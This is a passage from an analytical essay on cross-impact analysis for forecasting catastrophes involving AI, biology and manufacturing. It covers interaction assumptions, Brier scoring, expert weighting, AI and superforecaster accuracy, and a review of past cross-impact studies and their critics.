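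Undheim and Ahmad assumed that a "high" change alters an indicator's growth rate by 50%, a "medium" one by 30% and a "low" one by up to 10%. In most cases a single catastrophe slows growth without reversing it. They based the length of the damage on the Great Depression, so its effects last about ten years and are worst in the first five to seven.

Combinations, such as runaway AI with escaped synthetic organisms, follow different rules. Growth turns negative, and there is hardly any recovery before 2075. In a "monster" scenario that includes all five catastrophes, the rules also make the decline 1.1 to 1.3 times as severe.

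The model's main result is that the world recovers from a single catastrophe within about 25 years, but not from several that strike close together around 2050. This follows almost directly from the model's rules, because Undheim and Ahmad allowed recovery from a single catastrophe and nearly ruled it out for combinations.

World GDP grows by 3.5% a year in the paper's data. To show which assumption matters most, the rough calculation below applies a "high" change for the 25 years after 2050, then reverses its sign, then adds the largest multiple from the monster scenario. It illustrates the rules but does not reproduce the model.

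| Assumption | Annual growth | Size of the economy after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 3.5% | 2.4 times its starting size |
| Growth slows by half | 1.75% | 1.5 times |
| Growth reverses | −1.75% | 0.64 times |
| Growth reverses and the decline is 1.3 times as severe | −2.275% | 0.56 times |

The change from slower growth to shrinkage affects the result far more than the explicit interaction multiple does. Testing the conclusion would require evidence that two catastrophes turn a slowdown into a 25-year decline. Undheim and Ahmad cite the fall of earlier civilisations, which historians attribute to several causes, but do not use those cases to estimate the size of the effect.

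The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects also depends on how their damage is assumed to combine. According to the discussion in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, severe effects begin only with five to seven catastrophes if two together simply double the damage, but this changes dramatically if the effects are exponential. The abstract gives three to five, with a "modest interaction effect", and the conclusion gives two or more.

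These differences change the probability greatly. If five independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening over the period, the chance of at least two would be about 8%, of at least three about 0.9%, and of all five 0.001%. The real chances may be quite different, and the catastrophes are unlikely to be independent, but a planner would respond very differently to an 8% chance than to a 0.001% chance.

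The model does not support the references to extinction. It tracks economic decline and does not estimate deaths, and even the monster scenario does not reach extinction. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge both points and call for models of mortality. They also say they modelled the effect of every force on a single measure, economic growth.

Their more useful idea is that a second catastrophe does more damage if it arrives before the world has recovered from the first. Analysts can include that in a study of AI and biology without adopting the growth rates. They could ask experts how long hospitals and vaccine makers would need to recover from a major epidemic, and how many deaths they would expect from a second one during that time. They should also publish the results for several strengths of interaction, including none, so that readers can see how much of the estimated danger comes from that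 assumption.

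## Calibrating the probabilities

Publishing results for several strengths of interaction shows readers how much an assumption matters, but analysts can learn whether the experts' probabilities are accurate only by comparing forecasts with what later happens. That is difficult for a cross-impact matrix, because most of its cells describe what would follow from events that may never occur.

### Scoring one cell

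The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an expert gives R (unvetted robotic laboratories) a 40% chance overall and a 60% chance if A (AI that can guide novices) happens. The table compares the score for 60% with the score for 40%, which the expert would have entered if A made no difference.

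| By the end of 2030 | Score for 60% | Score for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A and R both happen | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A happens but R doesn't | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A doesn't happen | No score | No score |

If A doesn't happen, analysts can't check the 60% estimate, but they can score the probability of R without A that the expert's answers imply. With a 30% chance of A, the law of total probability puts that figure at 31%. The figure depends on three judgements, though, so a bad score would not show which of them was wrong.

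One score can't reliably show which expert is more accurate. Even if the true probability is 60%, an expert who says 40% will score better than one who says 60% four times in ten. Analysts would need about 100 independent cells like this one to tell the two experts apart with any confidence. The five-event study has 20 cells, and if two of its events happen, only eight get a score. Those eight aren't independent, because they all depend on the same five outcomes.

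Calibration is also too weak a test by itself. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always states an event's overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for decisions. In a matrix, that forecaster would set every multiplier to 1. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises this. If an event happens in 60% of futures where a second event occurs and 20% of futures where it doesn't, and both kinds of future are equally common, a constant forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on average. Forecasting 60% when the second event occurs and 20% when it doesn't scores 0.20.

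One way around the missing conditions is to test forecasters on a computer game. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv to study AI forecasters. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare what happens in both versions, so they can score every conditional forecast and see whether one event caused another or merely came with it. Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to epidemics, but the experiment should show how much harder conditional questions are than ordinary ones.

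### The epidemic itself

No such method works for H, the epidemic. After a year without an epidemic, an expert who gave it a 0.3% chance scores 0.000009 and one who gave it 1.5% scores 0.000225, both almost perfect. It would take about 250 epidemic-free years for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. Analysts therefore have to test something else and judge how far the result applies to H.

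The best substitute is a short-term question about the same link. For the cell from A to R, analysts could ask whether more companies will open remote laboratories within a year if a new model passes a stated test of robot programming. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, suggests other short-term measures, such as the share of DNA suppliers that voluntarily screen customers and orders.

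Accuracy on short-run questions is only indirect evidence of how well someone can forecast a catastrophe. Williams calls it an open question whether a good short-run record carries over to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, among the tournament's 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

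### How forecasters did on the Active Site trial

The trial of AI help for laboratory novices is a rare test of forecasts about one link in the five-event study. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked the superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in their survey what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second divided by first |
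|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Superforecasters estimated both success rates most accurately. Virologists, who knew the work best, did worst, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell in between. With groups this small, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three quarters of random resamples. Together with the tournament's 38 questions, these results are a reason to include superforecasters on a panel, but not to exclude specialists.

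The ranking changes for the ratio in the last column, which is closer to what a cross-impact multiplier records. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. We can't tell from the trial which group judged the link better, because the confidence interval for the ratio includes all three forecasts. But an expert can clearly make a large error on a marginal probability and a smaller one on a link, so analysts should score the two separately.

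The overestimate for the AI group was too large to be explained by chance, and Hong and colleagues had made a similar overestimate when they planned the trial. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

When most of the forecasters answered again three months later, knowing the results, their median estimate of epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The whole group's answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may just have moved their estimates towards the group's.

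When asked about hypothetical trial results, the forecasters roughly doubled their estimate of epidemic risk for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory (from 0.3% to 0.7%) and about quadrupled it for a tenfold uplift (to 1.3%). Both estimates are consistent with novices causing a third of the present risk and their contribution growing in proportion to their skill. A fivefold uplift would then give 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, and a tenfold uplift 1.2%. Parry and colleagues didn't ask about shares, but the assumed third is not far from the share in Righetti's model, where people without a biology doctorate account for about a quarter of today's risk. The doubling is still only a judgement, and repeating the trial would test the laboratory uplift but not its effect on epidemic risk.

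### Weighting experts by their record

Analysts can also test the experts rather than the forecasts. In Roger Cooke's 1991 method, experts first answer ten or more questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

Cooke gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how plausible the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if the stated ranges were right. An expert whose ranges contain the true value on only five of ten questions gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the true value by giving a very wide range. The expert's weight in the group forecast is the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum calibration score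 get no weight.

Parry and colleagues used a simpler method, scoring respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and looking separately at the best 15. This group consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. They describe the cut-off at the top fifth as arbitrary. In the first survey, the group's median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. The middle half of the group's estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, which is still a 70-fold range, compared with 200-fold for the full sample.

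Weighting experts helps less here than in fields with more routine outcomes. Someone who predicts well how novices will cope in a laboratory may have no special insight into how many people would attempt an attack. Test questions for a cross-impact study should therefore cover each kind of link in the matrix, and an expert might deserve a high weight for some cells and a low one for others.

### Historical rates and second opinions

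Analysts can check some probabilities against historical rates. Williams reports that teams in the 2022 tournament most often put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued to 2100, the chance of such an event would be 20–24%. Most forecasters gave lower estimates, mainly because of modern medicine, but the historical rate gave them a specific figure to debate.

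Forecasters mostly had no precedents for deliberate attacks. They disagreed about whether to count attempted or suspected attacks, and most counted only confirmed ones that met a question's criteria, so the historical rate was zero for most of the bioweapons questions. But even if no human-caused epidemic on the scale of H had happened in 80 years, an annual risk as high as 3.7% would be compatible with the record, so we can't use the record to choose between 0.3% and 1.5%. The zero is also disputable, because the influenza epidemic of 1977, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Counting it would raise the rate to 1.25% a year. Where there is no precedent, Righetti borrows rates from other fields. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on which field the analyst thinks is similar.

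Another check is to ask a separate panel, which often shows that the first panel's estimates settled little. After the 2022 tournament, seven biology-risk experts gave a median 1% chance that pathogens would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.012%, about 80 times lower. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for two specific routes, laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with these routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Cross-impact analysis is useful here because it makes people show how their estimates for each route produce their overall estimate.

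Agreement between surveys can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel and the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed both gave a baseline of 0.3%, but the institute ran both surveys, so the second figure is hardly independent confirmation.

Two well-calibrated forecasters can agree and both be wrong. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives an example in which it rains on two thirds of the days at the start and end of a period and never in the middle. One forecaster can't tell the start from the middle, and another can't tell the middle from the end, so each says 1/3 for the two parts they can't tell apart. Both are calibrated, but in the middle they agree on 1/3 when the true chance is zero. Someone with long records of both forecasters could work this out, but nobody has such records for epidemics.

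### Do conditional questions and coherence help?

Cross-impact analysis relies on experts judging conditional probabilities more accurately than they judge events directly, which Gordon called unproved in 1994. The little evidence since then mostly suggests that they don't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models around 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The survey answers about AI and virology also weakly suggest that people overreact to a capability they have to imagine.

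Neither finding compares the same people on the same events, but an experiment could. Half of a panel would estimate the chance of R directly. The other half would estimate the chance of A, and the chance of R with and without A. Analysts would then calculate the chance of R from those estimates. After about 100 near-term questions, the Brier scores would show which half did better.

The case for coherence is stronger, but narrow. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows how the rules of probability can be used to derive calibrated forecasts, including conditional ones, from other calibrated forecasts. The derived forecasts get their accuracy from the inputs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) cite a proof that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is another set that is more accurate on average across the events, however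 those events turn out.

For example, suppose an expert gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. Whether or not the event happens, the two Brier scores add up to 0.52, and changing both figures to 50% lowers the total to 0.50. The guarantee applies to the total but not to each cell, because if the event happens, the forecast that it would happen scores worse at 50% than at 60%.

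The guaranteed improvement in score is tiny for an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.42% and the chance of both an epidemic and event A at 0.6%. These figures contradict each other, because the combination can't be more likely than the epidemic alone. Changing both to 0.51% removes the contradiction but improves the total score by less than two millionths. Analysts should still repair such judgements, because a program can't calculate sensible results from contradictory probabilities, but they shouldn't tell readers that the repair has made the epidemic forecast more accurate.

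### Language models as forecasters

Language models could answer hundreds of conditional questions in an afternoon, and on ordinary questions they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters on its test ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

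Metaculus runs tournaments in which the ten best bots face ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means a draw.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Including more bots did not improve the forecasts, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

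People and models also seem to make partly different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than prediction markets on 1,610 hard questions, but the average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone. A study could reasonably add a good model's estimates to those of its expert panel.

These results don't cover conditional judgement, where the 2025 models were weak, or AI progress itself, which are the two things a matrix about AI needs most. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and the Navier–Stokes solution came in September.

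The probabilities a model gives can also be inconsistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances that stock returns would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting at the stated probabilities (a Dutch book). In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%.

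The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. The main model became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, which is a problem for cross-impact analysis because it relies on joint and conditional probabilities. Showing the model a relevant news headline also made it less coherent. Anyone who uses a simulated expert panel to fill a matrix should therefore test its estimates for coherence, as they would a human panel's.

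Models that ranked higher for coherence also tended to rank higher for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) similarly found that models with more consistent conditional estimates tended to have better Brier scores. Analysts can therefore use coherence to choose a model before they know any outcomes. Repairing a weak model's answers may not make them as accurate as a strong model's, though, because a more capable model may be better at both coherence and accuracy.

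### Belief and frequency in a survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to label such numbers. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 AI risks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

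The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new precautions. Their estimates for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Saeri and colleagues state that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not mean that the true chance is 95% likely to fall in that range.

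They also give reasons why the beliefs might be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a proven record, and some had volunteered. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters that kill 800 million people, so part of the gap comes from different definitions.

Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their survey results that way, because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helps make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts also estimated the same risks with "pragmatic" precautions in place, but the description of those precautions was so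 brief that the experts may have imagined different policies. Any conditional question with a loosely worded condition has this problem.

Unlike estimates of extinction, these probabilities are high enough to test. Eighteen of the 24 risks have a probability of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%, so on average about two should become catastrophic by September 2030. That average holds whether or not the risks are correlated. If none does, the experts were probably too pessimistic, but correlation would weaken that evidence by making it more likely that all 24 risks fail to become catastrophic.

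### How errors grow, and what to report

Small errors in a cross-impact matrix compound when multipliers are combined. If three multipliers are each too high by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. Suppose an epidemic has a 0.3% chance of occurring, and three events each double its odds. If all three events happen, the true risk is about 2.4%. If experts say that each event triples the odds, the program will calculate a risk of 7.5%.

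If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2. But the same panel usually supplies all three numbers, and most forecasters of the Active Site trial erred in the same direction. Any error in the starting probability also carries through in full, and the experts' estimates of it differ by much more than a factor of 3.4.

A study should therefore report results to one significant figure at most, with a range found by rerunning the matrix with all the doubtful multipliers lowered, then all raised. In the example, dividing or multiplying each doubling by 1.5 gives a range of 0.7% to 7.5%. The study should also show the spread of individual answers, since a confidence interval around the average doesn't show it, and state which links are based on measurements, elicited numbers or guesses.

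For the link from A to H, a fair statement might be that forecasters put the annual risk at about 0.3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.005% and 1%, and expected a fivefold laboratory uplift to roughly double that risk. Analysts should add that the same forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success in the trial about fivefold. If a policy looks worthwhile at both ends of the range, analysts can recommend it despite this uncertainty. If it looks worthwhile at only one end, they should name the judgement their recommendation depends on and say what near-term evidence would change that judgement.

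## What past studies got right and wrong

The obvious way to test cross-impact analysis is to compare the forecasts in old studies with what happened. Such studies go back to 1968, but almost nobody seems to have made the comparison, so there is hardly any evidence about how well the method predicts.

Besides predicting correctly, a study can also succeed by finding an important scenario that others had missed or by improving somebody's decision. It can do one of these without the others. A correct flood forecast is worth little if nobody reads it. A study that gives a flood a 10% chance and persuades a city to build a wall may be worth its cost even if the flood never comes.

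### Predicting what happened

In their 1968 experiments, Gordon and Hayward tried their program on the American decision to deploy the Minuteman nuclear missile, which entered service in 1962, and on the future of transport. They drew up the lists of events from publications, interviews and their own opinions, estimated the probabilities and links themselves, and ran each matrix a thousand times.

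The Minuteman exercise comes closest to a retrospective test, but Gordon and Hayward already knew that the missile had been deployed when they chose the events and scored the links between them. A result that favoured deployment would therefore be weak evidence that the method works. A fair test needs estimators who don't know the outcome, which would rule out most missile experts. A language model trained only on text from before the deployment decision might qualify, and it could fill in other old matrices the same way.

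In the transport study, the other events raised the probability of fast underground trains more than that of any other future mode of transport. High-speed railways have since spread across Europe and East Asia, mostly above ground, so a generous judge might call this half right. But the result was not specific enough to score, because an event whose probability rises a lot, say from 5% to 15%, is still unlikely to happen.

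The CIA first tried the method on Rhodesia, where a white-minority government was fighting a guerrilla war. *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) reports that the agency's country analysts received the study very well, but gives none of its probabilities. Frank Moritz described the study in a chapter of *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (1979), which Heuer edited. Both accounts came out before the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980, too early to compare the forecast with that outcome, and no later comparison seems to have appeared.

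Heuer's division did test a different method against events. For six months, panels of experts updated a model of political violence in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia to see whether it could predict changes. Heuer calls the results mixed and says the model needed considerable reworking. These results are more useful than knowing that analysts liked the Rhodesia study.

Gordon mentions two French studies that Godet describes in detail. In 1974 the consultancy SEMA examined events that could affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990, and in 1977 SEMA and its partner Economia studied nuclear power. Gordon gives no forecast or outcome for either. Duperrin and Godet, in *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*, also applied SMIC, Godet's method for repairing contradictory answers, to nuclear energy. Godet (1979), in *The crisis in forecasting and the emergence of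 the "prospective" approach*, included case studies of energy and air transport, but it appeared 11 years before 1990, too early to check the air traffic study against the full period.

Both deadlines are long past, and there are good public records of passengers and reactors, so anyone with the original probabilities could score these studies quickly. The right baseline would be the same experts' marginal probabilities, treated as independent, because that comparison would show whether the matrix added anything to what the experts already knew.

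In the first laboratory example, the expert gave the two events chances of 50% and 40%, and a 30% chance that both would happen. A simple forecast that ignores the link between them would put the chance of both at 20%. If both events happen, the matrix is more accurate by a factor of 1.5. If only the second happens, the matrix is less accurate by a factor of two, because it gave that outcome 10% instead of 20%. Each study yields only one such result, so judging the method would take dozens of studies.

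Blanning and Reinig's 1999 study used group decision software to explore the future of Hong Kong after Britain returned it to China. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of its results with what happened, either. How accurate a loosely worded forecast looked would depend on when somebody checked it. For example, a forecast such as "Hong Kong keeps its freedoms" would have looked much more accurate in 2010 than after the national security law of 2020.

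### A partial check of Helmer's model

*Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources* (Helmer, 1978) describes nine events clearly enough that we can check whether they have happened. Its model divided the years from 1977 to 2027 into ten periods and let players representing the United Nations, the United States and the oil exporters' group OPEC respond to events. Helmer warned that his numbers were illustrations, accurate only to an order of magnitude, so scoring his probabilities would be unfair. The events themselves are still worth checking, although the period the model covers has about a year left.

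| Helmer's event | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A breeder reactor of at least 500 megawatts | Happened in 1980, in the Soviet Union |
| A solar power plant of at least 500 megawatts | Happened by the mid-2010s |
| A fusion power plant of at least 500 megawatts | Has not happened |
| Economical storage of large quantities of electricity | Has arguably happened, with large batteries on many grids |
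| Extraction of minerals at less than half the previous cost | Hard to judge |
| Removal of pollution at less than half the previous cost | Hard to judge |
| Non-agricultural food that could add 20% to world food production | Has probably not happened |
| Economical control of regional weather | Has not happened |
| Economical manufacture of many chemical elements | Has not happened |

The three events with a stated capacity are easy to check, but the two about halving costs aren't, because minerals and pollutants have many different costs and Helmer didn't say which to use. Analysts who write events about AI and manufacturing could easily repeat this mistake, for instance by asking whether AI will "halve the cost of making parts".

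Helmer's model also included trends, such as world population, which it put at 5.3 billion in 1997. The real figure was about 5.9 billion. An error of 10% after 20 years is well within the accuracy he claimed, but population is one of the easiest things to forecast, since most people alive in 1997 had already been born by 1977.

### Finding a scenario that others had missed

The best case for the method here comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios for the 21st century, built around four stories about population, growth, technology and international cooperation. Experts developed the stories largely by discussion, and modellers then added numbers. In 2012 Schweizer and Kriegler used cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis to test how self-consistent the official scenarios were and to look for others.

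They found that carbon-intensive futures, in which coal powers economic growth, were highly self-consistent but underrepresented in the official set. One official variant did assume rapid growth with heavy use of fossil fuels, but a researcher who picked a few scenarios from the set could easily have overlooked it.

Coal-powered growth looks less likely now than it did in 2012. World coal use had grown quickly in the decade before then, mainly because of China, so coal-powered growth described the recent past well. But Schweizer and Kriegler could already see that growth, so the match doesn't count as a successful forecast. Since about 2013, coal use has grown much more slowly and solar power has become far cheaper. Many energy researchers now think coal use is unlikely to multiply over this century, though the scenarios run to 2100, so the question is still open.

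A scenario can be worth considering even if it doesn't come true, so this still seems a real success for CIB. It is less impressive the more scenarios the method produces, because a long enough list will always include something others missed. In a fairer test, a CIB study and an ordinary workshop would each add the same number of scenarios to an official set, and independent judges could then rate the additions without knowing their source.

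Researchers also applied CIB to the next generation of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. One of these pathways describes rapid growth based on fossil fuels, which fits Schweizer and Kriegler's finding but doesn't show that their work led to its inclusion. Across the two exercises, CIB brought out effects of social factors, such as the quality of governance, that the usual models of energy and the economy don't include explicitly. A study of AI and biology involves similar factors, including how well governments enforce their own rules.

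### Changing a decision

It is even harder to find evidence that a study improved a decision. The Paris study at least had a client with decisions to make, the airport authority, but Gordon doesn't report what the authority did with the results. *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009), a guide from SEMA, describes a process in which analysts choose the essential variables, study the strategies of the main actors, use SMIC to select the possible end states, write scenarios that lead to them, and only then help the client decide.

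According to the summary that Gordon quotes, a 1991 study by Schuler and colleagues simulated a softwood lumber market supplied by Canada and the United States and compared three investment strategies under six sets of conditions. They advised the Canadian industry to invest in both processing and new products. We can't learn from the summary whether firms followed the advice or profited from it. Even a follow-up might not show whether the advice raised profits, because American duties on Canadian lumber affected profits whatever the firms invested in.

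Gordon also quotes a summary of a 1990 experiment that combined Delphi with cross-impact analysis to study the European car industry. According to the summary, the panel quickly came to understand some important issues facing the industry up to 2000. The panel may well have learned this, which is a benefit. But people can feel that they understand an industry better without forecasting it better, and the summary includes no test of the panel's understanding or its forecasts.

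Heuer distinguishes between analysts liking a method and using it. CIA country analysts were typically sceptical of or hostile to his division's projects at first, but ended up calling the work interesting and worthwhile. The division distributed hundreds of copies of its reports. Yet Heuer thought the true test was whether other analysts changed their own attitudes and procedures, and by that measure he found success "more modest than we might hope".

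Measuring a study's influence on decisions would not take much effort. Decision-makers could write down what they intend to do and why, both before and after they see the results. If the Finnish Defence Forces had done this for the 3D-printing study, we might know whether the advice to start collecting digital models early changed their plans or only confirmed them.

### The criticisms of the 1970s

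The early critics concentrated on the mathematics, and they had a good target in Gordon and Hayward's formula. In simplified notation, it was

P′ = P + sP(1 − P),

where P is an event's old probability, P′ is its new one, and s lies between −1 and 1. The value of s depends on the direction and strength of the link and on timing. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but Selwyn Enzer objected that it prevents any event from having a large effect on an unlikely one.

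In the 1968 program, a link at full strength can raise a probability from 50% to 75%, but it can raise 0.3% only to 0.6%. This is a serious fault for a study of catastrophes. The biology experts who raised their estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% could not have entered that judgement in the program.

Gordon and Hayward had already said that they chose the formula partly for convenience and that others should be tried. The odds ratios in Gordon's later version solve the problem, since a ratio of 5 raises a probability of 0.3% to about 1.5%. Gordon and Hayward had also conceded that ignoring events that fail to happen was an oversimplification, and later versions corrected that too.

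Other objections concerned how analysts ran and interpreted the matrix. Johnson found that average probabilities settled after about 50 plays. Fifty plays may be enough for a rough estimate of a common event's probability, but an event with a 1% chance per play will not occur at all in about 60% of sets of 50 plays. Johnson also warned that a shift in probability can be statistically significant but too small to matter for policy.

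Mitchell and Tydeman criticised how several studies had chosen their events, and said the original method had no measure of the experts' uncertainty. By then, Enzer had begun to collect the estimates by Delphi and to report the spread of answers as well as the average. This showed how much the experts disagreed, but Delphi also had critics, including Sackman, who wrote his assessment for RAND, where Delphi was developed.

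Dalkey's objection has held up best. He pointed out that a matrix of pairs can't show how likely whole scenarios are relative to each other without further judgements or assumptions about larger combinations. Algorithms have improved over the past fifty years, but they still need those judgements or assumptions.

By the middle of the decade, criticism was strong enough that McLean titled an article "Does cross-impact forecasting have a future?" Jackson and Lawton also judged the method unfavourably around that time. People kept using it, and Gordon wrote in 1994 that work had shifted from developing the method to applying it. Checking the forecasts from these applications could have shown whether the critics were right about them, but no one did.

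### Why the results are missing

Published studies report their matrices far more often than the eventual outcomes, partly because an article comes out when the matrix is finished. The outcomes arrive ten or twenty years later, when the people involved have moved on to other work.

Some studies could not have shown whether cross-impact analysis forecasts accurately. *Development and evaluation of cross-impact analysis as a crisis decision-aid* (Schindler, 1979) compared several versions of the method and demonstrated one on an imaginary crisis in South Asia. The 14 criteria for the comparison included the number of estimates and the complexity of the calculations, but not whether a version's earlier forecasts had come true. The omission is understandable because there was almost nothing to check in 1979, but it meant that analysts chose between versions on grounds other than accuracy.

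The neglect of evaluation extends beyond cross-impact analysis. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises a report that found robust evidence for forecasting by human judgement and for quantitative prediction, but little for foresight methods, the wider family to which cross-impact analysis usually belongs. It also describes the foresight field as uninterested in evaluating itself. French state planners, too, rarely went back to assess the content or influence of their long-term studies.

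Consultancies may know more about cross-impact analysis than has been published. Panula-Ontto suspected that more money went into this work at consultancies than at universities, and that some good techniques might never have been documented. He also knew of no comprehensive review comparing the documented ones.

If consultancies publish, they are likely to choose their successes. Suppose they carry out 40 studies, each with a one in four chance of looking right by luck. About ten will look right, and if only those ten are published, readers will see a perfect record for a method that may have no predictive value. The bias could also run the other way, because a client who gains an advantage from a good forecast has a reason to keep it secret. Correcting for either bias requires a list of all the studies.

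Analysts could prevent this by publishing the matrix, the dated events and a review date before any outcome is known. They should also name a reviewer, preferably someone from outside the original team.

### How far these cases resemble AI

Even if cross-impact analysis has worked well in one field, it might not work well for AI, biology, robotics and manufacturing. Fields differ in how quickly they change, how much data exists and whether people are trying to cause harm.

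| Study | Similar to AI and biology | Advantages that AI and biology lack |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missile | Several technologies had to work together, including solid fuel, guidance and light warheads | One government made the decision, and the estimators knew the outcome |
| Rhodesia | Opponents adapted to each other, and there were few close precedents | Experts had one country and a small number of leaders to follow |
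| Air traffic at Paris | Sudden shocks, such as a jump in the oil price, could upset a trend | Passenger records were long, and airports change slowly |
| Nuclear power | An accident could change the law | Plants take years to build, and everyone can count them |
| Climate panel's scenarios | Technology, growth and policy affect one another worldwide | Records of energy and population are long, and change takes decades |
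| 3D printing in Finland | It covers part of the same technology as desktop manufacturing | Most of its outcomes are ordinary, and one organisation controls several of them |

The Minuteman study is the closest match for compounding, because a light warhead is of little use in such a missile without a rocket and guidance good enough to deliver it. It is also the study most affected by hindsight. The climate re-analysis has the best evidence of success, but its subject had more data and changed more slowly than AI does. The Finnish study is a good match for manufacturing, and its deadline is 2035.

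Even a perfect record on events with probabilities between 10% and 90% would give little reason to trust the matrix for an event as unlikely as H.

One advantage of AI's speed is that results come in sooner. The last outcomes in a study of Paris airports weren't known for 16 years. Twenty studies of AI, each covering ten events over three years, would produce 200 outcomes by about 2030, although many would depend on the same few advances. Kilian and colleagues' 2023 scenarios of AI are already old enough for a first check.

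## Choosing between cross-impact analysis and other methods

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses morphological analysis to develop its AI scenarios, though Koessler and Schuett cite them as an example of cross-impact analysis. Morphological analysis lists every combination of outcomes and removes those whose outcomes contradict each other. Analysts can also use Bayesian networks, direct questions to forecasters, written stories or role-play. They can apply any of these methods to the same five events: AI guidance for novices (A), unvetted robotic laboratories (R), desktop machines (M), strict legal checks (S) and a major epidemic (H).

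### Morphological analysis

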